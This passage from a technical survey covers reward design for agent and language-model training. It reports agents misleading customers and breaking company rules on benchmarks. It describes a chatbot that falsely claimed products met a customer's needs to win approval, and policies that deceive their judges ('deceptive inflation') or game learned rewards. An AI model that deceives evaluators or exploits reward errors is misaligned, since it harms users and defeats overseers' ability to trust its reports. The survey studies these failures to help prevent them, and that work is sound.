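They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, with four attempts at every task.

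| Model and setting | Tasks completed | Completed and passed all six checks | Share of completions that failed a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In the shop, Mistral-Large-3 completed more tasks than Kimi-K2-Thinking but completed fewer without a violation. Choosing between them by completion rate would have meant picking the model that more often misled customers or broke rules.

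The checks count all violations equally, though some are much more serious than others. An agent fails for misquoting the refund policy just as it does for issuing a forbidden refund. When Cao and colleagues sorted the airline violations by type, actions against company rules made up 35% of them for GPT-5, 30% for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 24% for Mistral-Large-3. False statements about rules or data were more common for Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. The share of completed tasks in which the agent did something forbidden must therefore be well below the figure in the last column of the table.

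GPT-5 also judged the conversations, including its own. The researchers read all 131 airline completions it had flagged and agreed with it in 94–95% of cases, so few of those flags were false alarms. This check doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed, or whether it missed more in its own conversations.

The study tested finished models, so it can't show that training on outcomes caused the violations. But by its figures, if a developer trained Mistral-Large-3 on the benchmark's completion score, about three quarters of the attempts that earned a 1 would contain a violation, and each would get the same weight as a clean success in its group. Whether training then made violations more or less common would depend on how often they occur in failed attempts, just as the change in toxicity depends on how common it is among the patients who die.

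### Finer credit from the same checks

Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that GRPO's uniform credit may reinforce mistakes in successful trajectories and penalise useful work in failed ones. Their method uses a language model to compare successes with failures and pick a short segment of a successful attempt that may have made the difference. The researchers then restart the agent several times from just before the segment and several times from just after it. If the success rate is higher from the later point, the actions in the segment get a bonus proportional to the difference. On household, shopping and search tasks, the method improved the average score over GRPO by a relative 9.9% for a 2-billion-parameter model and 7.1% for a 4-billion-parameter one.

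The bonus estimates how much the segment changed the chance of success, so it doesn't reflect side effects that leave that chance unchanged, just as the value function didn't reflect nerve damage. A coding agent might delete a user's notes while fixing a bug. If 60% of restarts would succeed both before and after the deletion, the bonus is zero, and the deletion keeps the positive advantage of the whole attempt. A mistake that lowered the success rate would also keep that advantage, because Jung and colleagues ignore negative estimates and only add credit for decisions that raised the rate.

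Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, get their extra information from the tests that decide whether a task is finished. Their main environment is AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. In one illustrative task, the agent has to move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and switch off two others, and a program checks each of the three changes. During training, the program reruns the checks after every turn. The progress Φ is the fraction passed, and each turn earns a reward for the change in Φ. Over a whole attempt, these rewards and the outcome reward R add up to

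$$S = R + c\,(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$$

where Φ₀ and Φ_T are the progress at the start and end, and c is 0.5. An agent that reads the list of alarms and stops scores 0. One that makes two of the three changes scores 0.33, and one that makes all three scores 1.5. Under GRPO with an outcome-only reward, the two failures would have tied.

Every successful attempt still gets the same score of 1.5, because it passes all the checks and so R and Φ_T are both 1. An agent that makes all three changes but also deletes a fourth alarm that the user wanted to keep would get 1.5 too.

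| Attempt | Score if no check covers the fourth alarm | Score if a check covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the list and stops | 0 | 0 |
| Makes two of three changes | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Makes all three changes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Makes all three and deletes the fourth alarm | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With a check that the fourth alarm still exists, the last attempt fails but still earns its full progress reward. Ma and colleagues count only checks that fail at the start towards progress, and this one passes at the start. The attempt therefore scores 0.5, more than the attempt that left one change undone and damaged nothing, although many users would rank the harmless attempt higher.

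The method also gives each turn its own credit, based on the outcome reward plus the progress still to come. Two consecutive turns differ in credit by the progress the earlier one made. Deleting the fourth alarm makes no progress on the three changes, so without a check on that alarm, the deletion gets the same credit as the turn after it. If the deletion comes just before the last of the three changes, in a group with the two failed attempts above, both turns get +1.59. A harmless look at the calendar at that point would also get +1.59.

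The extra credit helps models finish tasks. The table shows the share of ordinary test tasks that models of three sizes completed, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% |
| GRPO with progress added to the score | 65.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| ProCredit | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| ProCredit with discounting | 68.5% | 68.2% | 65.1% |

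Much of the new information comes from failures. When every attempt in a group failed, an outcome-only reward would have produced no update, but 55% of these groups at the smallest size and 39% at the middle size contained differences in progress. Adding the same progress to the total score helped little, so most of the gain came from crediting progress to the turn in which it occurred.

The last row tests the earlier prediction that discounting would separate successes by length. With a discount of 5% per turn, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92–94% of the groups in which every attempt succeeded. When recalculated without the discount, the figure was 5–16%. The models trained with the discount learned to take fewer turns, but they also completed fewer tasks. The losses were mostly on medium and hard tasks, where the models had learned to skip necessary steps.

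### Paying an agent to ask questions

Another option is to reward a part of the process that the final result reflects only weakly. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, do this in three simulated clinical tasks: diagnosing chest or abdominal pain, reviewing repeat prescriptions, and choosing the dose of a drug that prevents blood clots. A 4-billion-parameter medical language model begins with an incomplete case. At each turn, it either asks for one finding or commits to a decision. The reward for a case is

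$$R = U(\text{condition}, \text{decision}) - 0.03 \times \text{questions}$$

where U is a score that the researchers assigned to each decision for each hidden condition. This reward counts questions as well as the result, so asking fewer of them pays directly.

The best strategy for the diagnosis task asks 3.9 questions on average. In one high-risk case, it asks four questions, orders emergency treatment and earns a reward of 0.83. An agent that guessed the same treatment after one question would earn 0.92, a higher reward for a lucky guess than for a careful decision. Over many patients, however, guessing loses more reward than it saves.

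Murphy and Saenz compared ordinary GRPO on this reward with a version that added a bonus for informative questions during training. The bonus was a weight λ times the drop in uncertainty about the patient's condition, which they could calculate exactly because they had built the simulator. They scored both versions on the original reward alone. In the table, a case counts as solved if at least one of twelve attempts came within 0.03 of the best strategy's reward. The trained models' figures are means and standard deviations over three runs.

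| Diagnosis task | Average reward | Reward on high-risk cases | Moderate cases solved | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Result and question cost | 0.285 ± 0.027 | 0.098 ± 0.037 | 38% ± 18 | 1.8 |
| With credit for information | 0.313 ± 0.024 | 0.157 ± 0.057 | 67% ± 10 | 2.1 |

Training on the result raised the average reward, but the reward on high-risk patients fell. Only 2 of the 60 test patients were high-risk, however, and the untrained model solved one of those two cases. All three runs with information credit also solved that case, as did two of the three runs without it. The apparent difference in reliability is therefore due to one patient in one run. The 35 moderate cases are better evidence, with a gap of 29 percentage points, or about two and a half standard errors. The difference in average reward is only a little over one standard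 error.

This experiment is better evidence about delayed credit than about missing information. A wrong decision lowers U, so the reward reflects the harm of asking too little. The careful strategy would get the highest reward, but GRPO failed to find it. Rare emergencies contribute little to the average, whereas skipping a question always avoids a 0.03 penalty immediately. Even with the information credit, the model asked only about half as many questions as the best strategy.

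In the prescription task, the researchers first trained the model on examples of careful reviews and then applied GRPO. The average reward rose from 0.318 to 0.431, but on the seven high-risk patients it fell from 0.195 to 0.032 as the number of questions dropped from 2.8 to 1.3. Information credit did not prevent the fall in reward, which ended at 0.043 on the same patients. Each result comes from a single run. The starting policy also mattered. When the researchers removed every high-risk case from the examples for the diagnosis task, the model never chose emergency treatment in their samples, so reinforcement learning had no such attempts to reward.

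In the dosing task, the effect of the bonus is sensitive to its weight, λ. A useful question lowers uncertainty by about 0.33 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), so it receives a bonus of 0.33λ and a penalty of 0.03. The two balance at a λ of about 0.09. At 0.03 the bonus was too small to matter, and the model asked 1.2 questions per patient. At 0.1 it asked 2.7, close to the best strategy's 2.8. At 0.2 it asked 4.1, because an informative question then received a bonus of 0.066 during training even if no answer could have changed the dose. The average reward fell as the weight rose, from −0.010 to −0.036 to −0.091, again with one run at each setting. At 0.1 the model asked about the right number of questions, but its average reward was still lower than the untrained model's −0.022. Murphy and Saenz suggest instead rewarding the chance that an answer changes the best decision, since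 a question can reduce uncertainty without helping the patient.

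## When a learned reward still misses or misprices the harm

If a program checks only three alarms, it will not detect that the agent deleted a fourth. A judge who compares whole courses of treatment can penalize a harm that nobody listed in advance, but only after learning of it.

### Harms missing from the record

Suppose a doctor ranks patients by their discharge letters, some of which mention nerve damage. When a letter mentions none, the doctor believes that the patient is unharmed with probability 0.8. The earlier comparisons gave returns of 6.79 for clean survival, 4.60 for harmful survival and 0 for death, so the doctor values a survivor whose letter mentions no damage at 0.8 × 6.79 + 0.2 × 4.60, or 6.35. A reward model fitted to the doctor's choices will give 6.35 to every such survivor, including those with unreported damage. The policy can then gain 1.75 by switching from a drug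 whose damage is reported at discharge to one whose damage appears only later, even though the patient is no better off.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse judges of this kind. The judge observes O(τ), a partial record of trajectory τ, forms a belief B about what happened, and compares expected returns under that belief. Standard training then learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))\,G(\tau')$$

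where G is the true return. A policy that raises this learned return by making the judge overestimate it more shows *deceptive inflation*. The definition concerns averages only and requires no intent, so the switch of drugs qualifies. *Overjustification* means giving up true return to correct a judge's underestimate. Suppose a scan can prove that a patient's nerves are healthy, but its burden costs the patient 0.2. The learned return of a clean survival rises from 6.35 to 6.59 with the scan, so the policy orders it, while the true return falls from 6.79 to 6.59.

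Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that is best for the learned return but not the true return must show at least one of these faults, relative to a policy that is best only for the true return. For any policy, the average learned return minus the average true return equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This difference is larger for the policy trained on the learned return, because its average learned return is higher and its average true return is lower. Its average overestimate must therefore be larger, or its average underestimate smaller.

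A designer who knows what the judge believes can correct for it. Letters that report damage show that harmful survival has a return of 4.60, and solving 0.8x + 0.2 × 4.60 = 6.35 then gives 6.79 for clean survival. But if no letter reports the damage, the comparisons determine only the average of 6.35. Returns of 5.85 for clean survival and 8.36 for harmful survival fit them just as well, and more comparisons can't rule those values out.

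Lang and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated agent that installs software and can hide its error messages or produce needlessly long logs. The standard method learned a wrong policy in all four settings they report, and the corrected method found the best policy in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the comparisons didn't fully determine the return. The correction also used the judge's exact beliefs, which nobody would know if the judge were a real doctor.

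The reward model may also lack information. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that estimates a hidden condition from past observations, using a learned model of how the condition changes. More comparisons reduce one part of the error in the fitted reward, but the part caused by mistakes in the model of the condition remains however many comparisons the judge makes.

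Their guarantee requires old mistakes about the hidden condition to fade:

$$(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1$$

Here κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-step distributions from any two hidden conditions, and κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between the observations that two conditions produce. Permanent damage makes the theorem's condition hard to meet. If 5% of undamaged patients suffer permanent nerve damage in a month and no damaged patient recovers, κ_P is at most 0.05. The theorem's condition then holds only if κ_Φ exceeds 0.98, which means the observations reveal almost nothing about the damage. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method might still work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it for lasting harms. Testing nerve function directly would be safer than inferring it.

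### Harms that appear later

Some harms are absent from the record because they haven't happened yet. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested a remedy on a chatbot that advises customers choosing among three products and has product facts they lack. A language model played both the customer and the judge, and compared pairs of conversations. In one version, it judged them immediately after the advice. In the other, a simulation first showed the model whether the purchase had met the customer's needs.

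The true utility of a purchase was −1 if the product failed the customer's requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0. With immediate judgements, customer satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer wanted. When the judge learned the outcome before judging, satisfaction and utility both rose, and utility ended above zero. Delayed judgements also did better in a study with human participants.

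Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the prediction. That removes the incentive to mislead, but the simulator can still omit harms. If a simulator of chemotherapy left out delayed nerve damage, a survivor with the damage would get the same reward as one without it, no matter how far ahead the simulation ran. For an unfamiliar drug, someone has to follow real patients long enough to observe the damage.

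### Too few comparisons between survivors

Only about 60 in 1,000 random pairs of runs from the original starting policy contain one clean and one harmful survivor, so few comparisons measure the side effects directly. If the judge prefers the clean run in 9 of 10 such pairs, the estimated reward gap is 2.20, with a standard error of about 0.43. After survival training cuts clean survivals to 1.3% of runs, 1,000 random pairs include only about 26 such pairs, and the standard error rises to 0.65. Deliberately selecting 500 such pairs would reduce it to 0.15.

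Choosing pairs by their outcomes doesn't bias the fit if the Bradley–Terry formula is correct, because the formula then predicts the judge's choice for any pair. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) suggests selecting the most informative pairs to save the judge's time. Under Bradley–Terry, the information in one comparison is P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the judge prefers the first trajectory. This is 0.09 when a clean survival is compared with a harmful one, about 9 times the value for a harmful survival and a death, and 80 times the value for a clean survival and a death. Selecting for information would therefore favour pairs of survivors without anyone labelling them as important.

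Selection can't help if the data lack the necessary combination of features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe this problem for language models. Complete answers are rarely short, so comparisons provide little information about how judges value answers that are both complete and short. Likewise, if every patient with low toxicity also kept a large tumour, comparisons couldn't separate the effect of toxicity from that of tumour size. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions, which change one feature and leave the others alone. In a simulator, a designer can restart the same patient and lower a single dose. Hospital records don't allow this, so separating the effects there may require a trial.

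### Penalizing a correlate of the harm

A reward model can learn the wrong reward even from plentiful, accurate comparisons. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. The rankings came from the true reward function, and the reward models received all the information needed to reconstruct it. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one, with three random seeds for each.

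| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward scored the failing policies above the successful ones on all three tasks, so the fault lay in the reward, not the policy training. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a lower signed distance to the mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance. The two match in front of the face, but the signed distance keeps falling as the spoon moves behind the head. In the reaching task, speed happened to correlate weakly with reward in the recordings, and the trained robot folded its arm and spun.

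Similarly, a reward model for medical treatment might penalize nausea because nausea usually accompanies nerve damage. It would rank recorded patients well, but a policy trained on it could switch to a drug that damages nerves without causing nausea.

When the reward model for the feeding task had no information about the food on the spoon, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, as the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy with the same limited information still succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained on the true reward. So a reward model needs information about a harm to learn the right penalty, even though a policy may be able to avoid the harm without observing it.

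Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching task. For itch scratching, it helped to add an input indicating whether the robot had scratched successfully, while more data and larger networks didn't help. Similarly, the designer of a treatment reward could supply a direct measure of nerve function so the network wouldn't have to infer it from dozens of blood tests. Tien and colleagues also tried penalizing the policy for moving away from the training data, but the policy exploited the penalty too and performed worse.

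Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which a reward model's correlations reflect causes. The data must cover every combination of features, and the judges' tastes must not be linked to the cases they judge. In their example, medical experts ask specialised questions and also prefer answers full of technical detail, so pooled data mix the effect of the detail with the effect of who is judging. If lenient specialists graded the sickest patients' cases, a reward model could likewise wrongly score severe illness as an advantage. Assigning cases to judges at random breaks the link, though judges may still disagree.

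### Rating decisions instead of results

The usual assumption, that a judge adds up the rewards in each clip, is the *partial return* model. The alternative from Knox and colleagues, in which the judge rates the decisions themselves, is the *regret* model:

$$P_{\text{partial return}} = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_{\tau_1} r - \sum_{\tau_2} r\Bigr), \qquad P_{\text{regret}} = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_{\tau_1} A^* - \sum_{\tau_2} A^*\Bigr)$$

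Each formula gives the probability that the judge prefers τ₁, where σ is the logistic function. A*(s,a) is the best average return still available after taking action a in state s, minus the best available before taking it. It is 0 for the best action and negative for any other.

Suppose a judge compares two clips of a first month of treatment, one with a sensible dose and one with a reckless dose that will cause damage later. If neither month contains any reward, the partial-return model predicts that the judge will prefer the sensible dose 50% of the time. If the reckless dose lowers the best achievable return by 1, the regret model predicts 73%. Knox and colleagues report that the regret model fitted the human judgements they collected better than the partial-return model did.

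Using an exact A* as the reward does no harm, but small errors in a learned estimate can accumulate. Comparisons between clips of equal length don't change if every step's score shifts by the same amount, so an estimate fitted to them can be off by a constant. Suppose doses are monthly, an ideal dose has an A* of 0, a fatal first dose has an A* of −5, and the estimate is 1.1 too low at every step. Six months of ideal doses then total −6.6, while death after one month totals −6.1, so training favors the fatal dose. If the estimate is too high at every step, the policy can increase its total reward by prolonging the episode.

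Knox and colleagues correct this by subtracting the highest score in each state, so the best action scores 0. In 90 small grid worlds, the policy trained on the corrected scores behaved just like one that picked the highest-scoring action. Picking that action directly is simpler and makes the reinforcement learning step unnecessary.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a less reassuring example. The judge scores a clip by adding its rewards to the value expected afterward, and the reward model scores states alone. With enough single-step comparisons, the learned reward equals that expected value plus a constant. A policy can then repeatedly collect the reward for a promising state without ever getting the benefit that made it promising.

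Their example has three states: a waiting state worth 0, an unpleasant intermediate state worth −1, and a goal worth a large amount M. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the waiting state for a long time. Suppose the wait averages 100 steps and the learned reward mistakenly gives the intermediate state M/20. A full cycle through the goal earns about M/97 per step, so the policy gets more learned reward by staying in the intermediate state forever, even though its true average reward there is −1, the lowest possible. For a patient, this would mean staying on chemotherapy indefinitely because chemotherapy usually precedes recovery.

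The two papers' judges would give the same answers about clips that start in the same state and involve no chance. The papers reach different conclusions because Knox and colleagues' reward scores the loss from each action, while Marklund and colleagues' reward scores the state itself. The reward in Xu, Kamra and Liu's cancer experiment is also based on states, but it gives nothing for remaining in a promising state because it counts only changes in a state's score.

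Comparing complete courses also reduces the mismatch, but *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this makes it harder for the reward model to identify which steps mattered. A judge of decisions must also know the risks beforehand, or a harmful dose will seem sensible.

### What a ranking implies about risk

A policy trained on the learned returns maximizes their average, so the returns also determine which risks it takes. Suppose one treatment always leads to harmful survival, while another leads to clean survival with probability p and otherwise to death. The policy prefers the gamble when

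$$6.79\,p > 4.60, \qquad \text{or} \quad p > 0.68$$

It therefore accepts up to a 32% risk of death to spare a patient the side effects.

Nobody asked the judge about that risk. The returns reflect only how reliably the judge ranked harmful survival above death (99 times in 100) and clean survival above harmful survival (9 times in 10). A doctor might rank them just as reliably and still refuse to accept more than a 5% risk of death for a chance at clean survival. To match that limit, harmful survival would have to be worth 95% as much as clean survival. With harmful survival at 4.60, that puts clean survival at 4.84, and the Bradley–Terry formula would then predict that the doctor prefers clean survival only 56% of the time. The learned returns would therefore match the doctor's limit only if the doctor could barely tell the two survivals apart, and ranking them more reliably would make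 the policy accept a higher risk of death.

A perfectly consistent judge makes the problem worse, because no comparison contradicts the ranking and both fitted gaps keep growing. The accepted risk depends on the ratio of the two gaps, and the fitting method and the choice of pairs then determine that ratio. Xu, Kamra and Liu's written rule is perfectly consistent. It always ranks a survivor above a death, but maximizing an average return doesn't preserve that priority.

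Regularization keeps the gaps finite without making their ratio meaningful. Suppose a judge always ranks clean survival first and death last, and the fit adds a penalty of half the sum of the three squared returns. Solving for the returns numerically, with 120 clean–death comparisons in every case, gives these results:

| Clean–harmful comparisons | Harmful–death comparisons | Accepted risk of death |
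|---|---|---|
| 60 | 360 | 39% |
| 210 | 210 | 50% |
| 360 | 60 | 61% |

The judge's opinions are the same in all three rows. Shifting comparisons from deaths to pairs of survivors measures side effects better, but it also raises the risk of death that the policy accepts.

Margins don't necessarily help either. The loss in Tan and colleagues' sepsis study uses a larger margin for more distant grades, but it still falls as the gap between them grows. A loss of max(0, m − d), where d is the gap and m the margin, reaches zero at d = m, so training can stop there. With gaps of 1 between clean and harmful survival and 19 between harmful survival and death, the policy would accept at most a 5% risk of death to avoid the harm. But the designer would have chosen that limit by setting the margins, just as the designer of a hand-written reward chooses the weight on toxicity.

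A separate limit on deaths protects survival more directly, but a limit on the average death rate still lets the policy gamble with some patients. Suppose the gamble offers a 70% chance of clean survival, so its average return is 4.75 and the policy prefers it to certain harmful survival. If the designer requires 95% of patients to survive, the policy can still gamble with one patient in six, because the 30% of them who die make up only 5% of all patients. Limiting the risk for each patient would prevent this. The designer could also measure the trade-off the policy has to make by asking the judge to compare the gambles themselves, such as certain harmful survival against a 95% chance of clean survival.

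### Errors that training exploits

Every learned reward contains errors, but only some of them affect the policy. In April 2026, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classified them by analysing exact policy gradients on a softmax policy. Here is how their categories apply to treatment:

| Error in the learned reward | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| A death gets a score that is too high but still below the policy's average | Harmless, because the policy still moves away from it |
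| A very rare result gets a wrong score | Harmless for a limited time |
| A bad result gets a higher score than clean survival | The policy can settle on the bad result |
| A common bad result gets a middling score | The policy can stall there |
| Harmful survival gets a low score | The policy can reach clean survival sooner |

The theorem caps the starting probability of the wrongly scored results, and the cap shrinks exponentially with training time. Suppose reward errors are at most 1 and action features have length at most 1. To keep the policy within 0.1 of one trained on correct rewards (in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event), the wrongly scored results must start below about 9 in a million for one unit of training time, and below about 4 in ten billion for two. The cap is probably far stricter than necessary, but it helps to reconcile this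 result with Tien and colleagues' spinning robot, because it allows for a behaviour that is too rare to matter at the start but dominates after a million training steps.

Training stalls because common results get more of the update. Suppose the policy starts with 1% clean survival, 39% harmful survival and 60% death. With returns of 6.79, 4.60 and 0, harmful survival gets about 22 times as much of the update as clean survival. Shang and colleagues prove that when the best result starts out rare enough, this effect can delay training for an arbitrarily long time. In simulations with a reward of 1 for the best result, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the rest, the policy concentrated on the mediocre result and stagnated. When they changed the 0.8 to −1, the policy moved directly towards the best result.

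The effect also appeared in a language model that had to satisfy two constraints in each response. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only responses that satisfied both could lead it to learn both. In some other cases, partial credit taught both constraints quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

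Accuracy on comparisons is therefore a weak guide to which reward model will train the best policy. The group trained four language models with 13 reward models and measured the improvement with a separate reward model treated as ground truth. They then adjusted the accuracy score to ignore wrong rankings in which every inferior response still scored below the policy's average. The adjusted score usually predicted improvement better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

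The error that speeds up training can also make the policy take bad risks. Shang and colleagues' theorem assumes that the policy can choose the best result directly, but a doctor can only choose a dose that makes survival without side effects more or less likely. If the learned reward scored survival with side effects as low as death, the policy would give up certain survival with side effects for even the smallest chance of survival without them.
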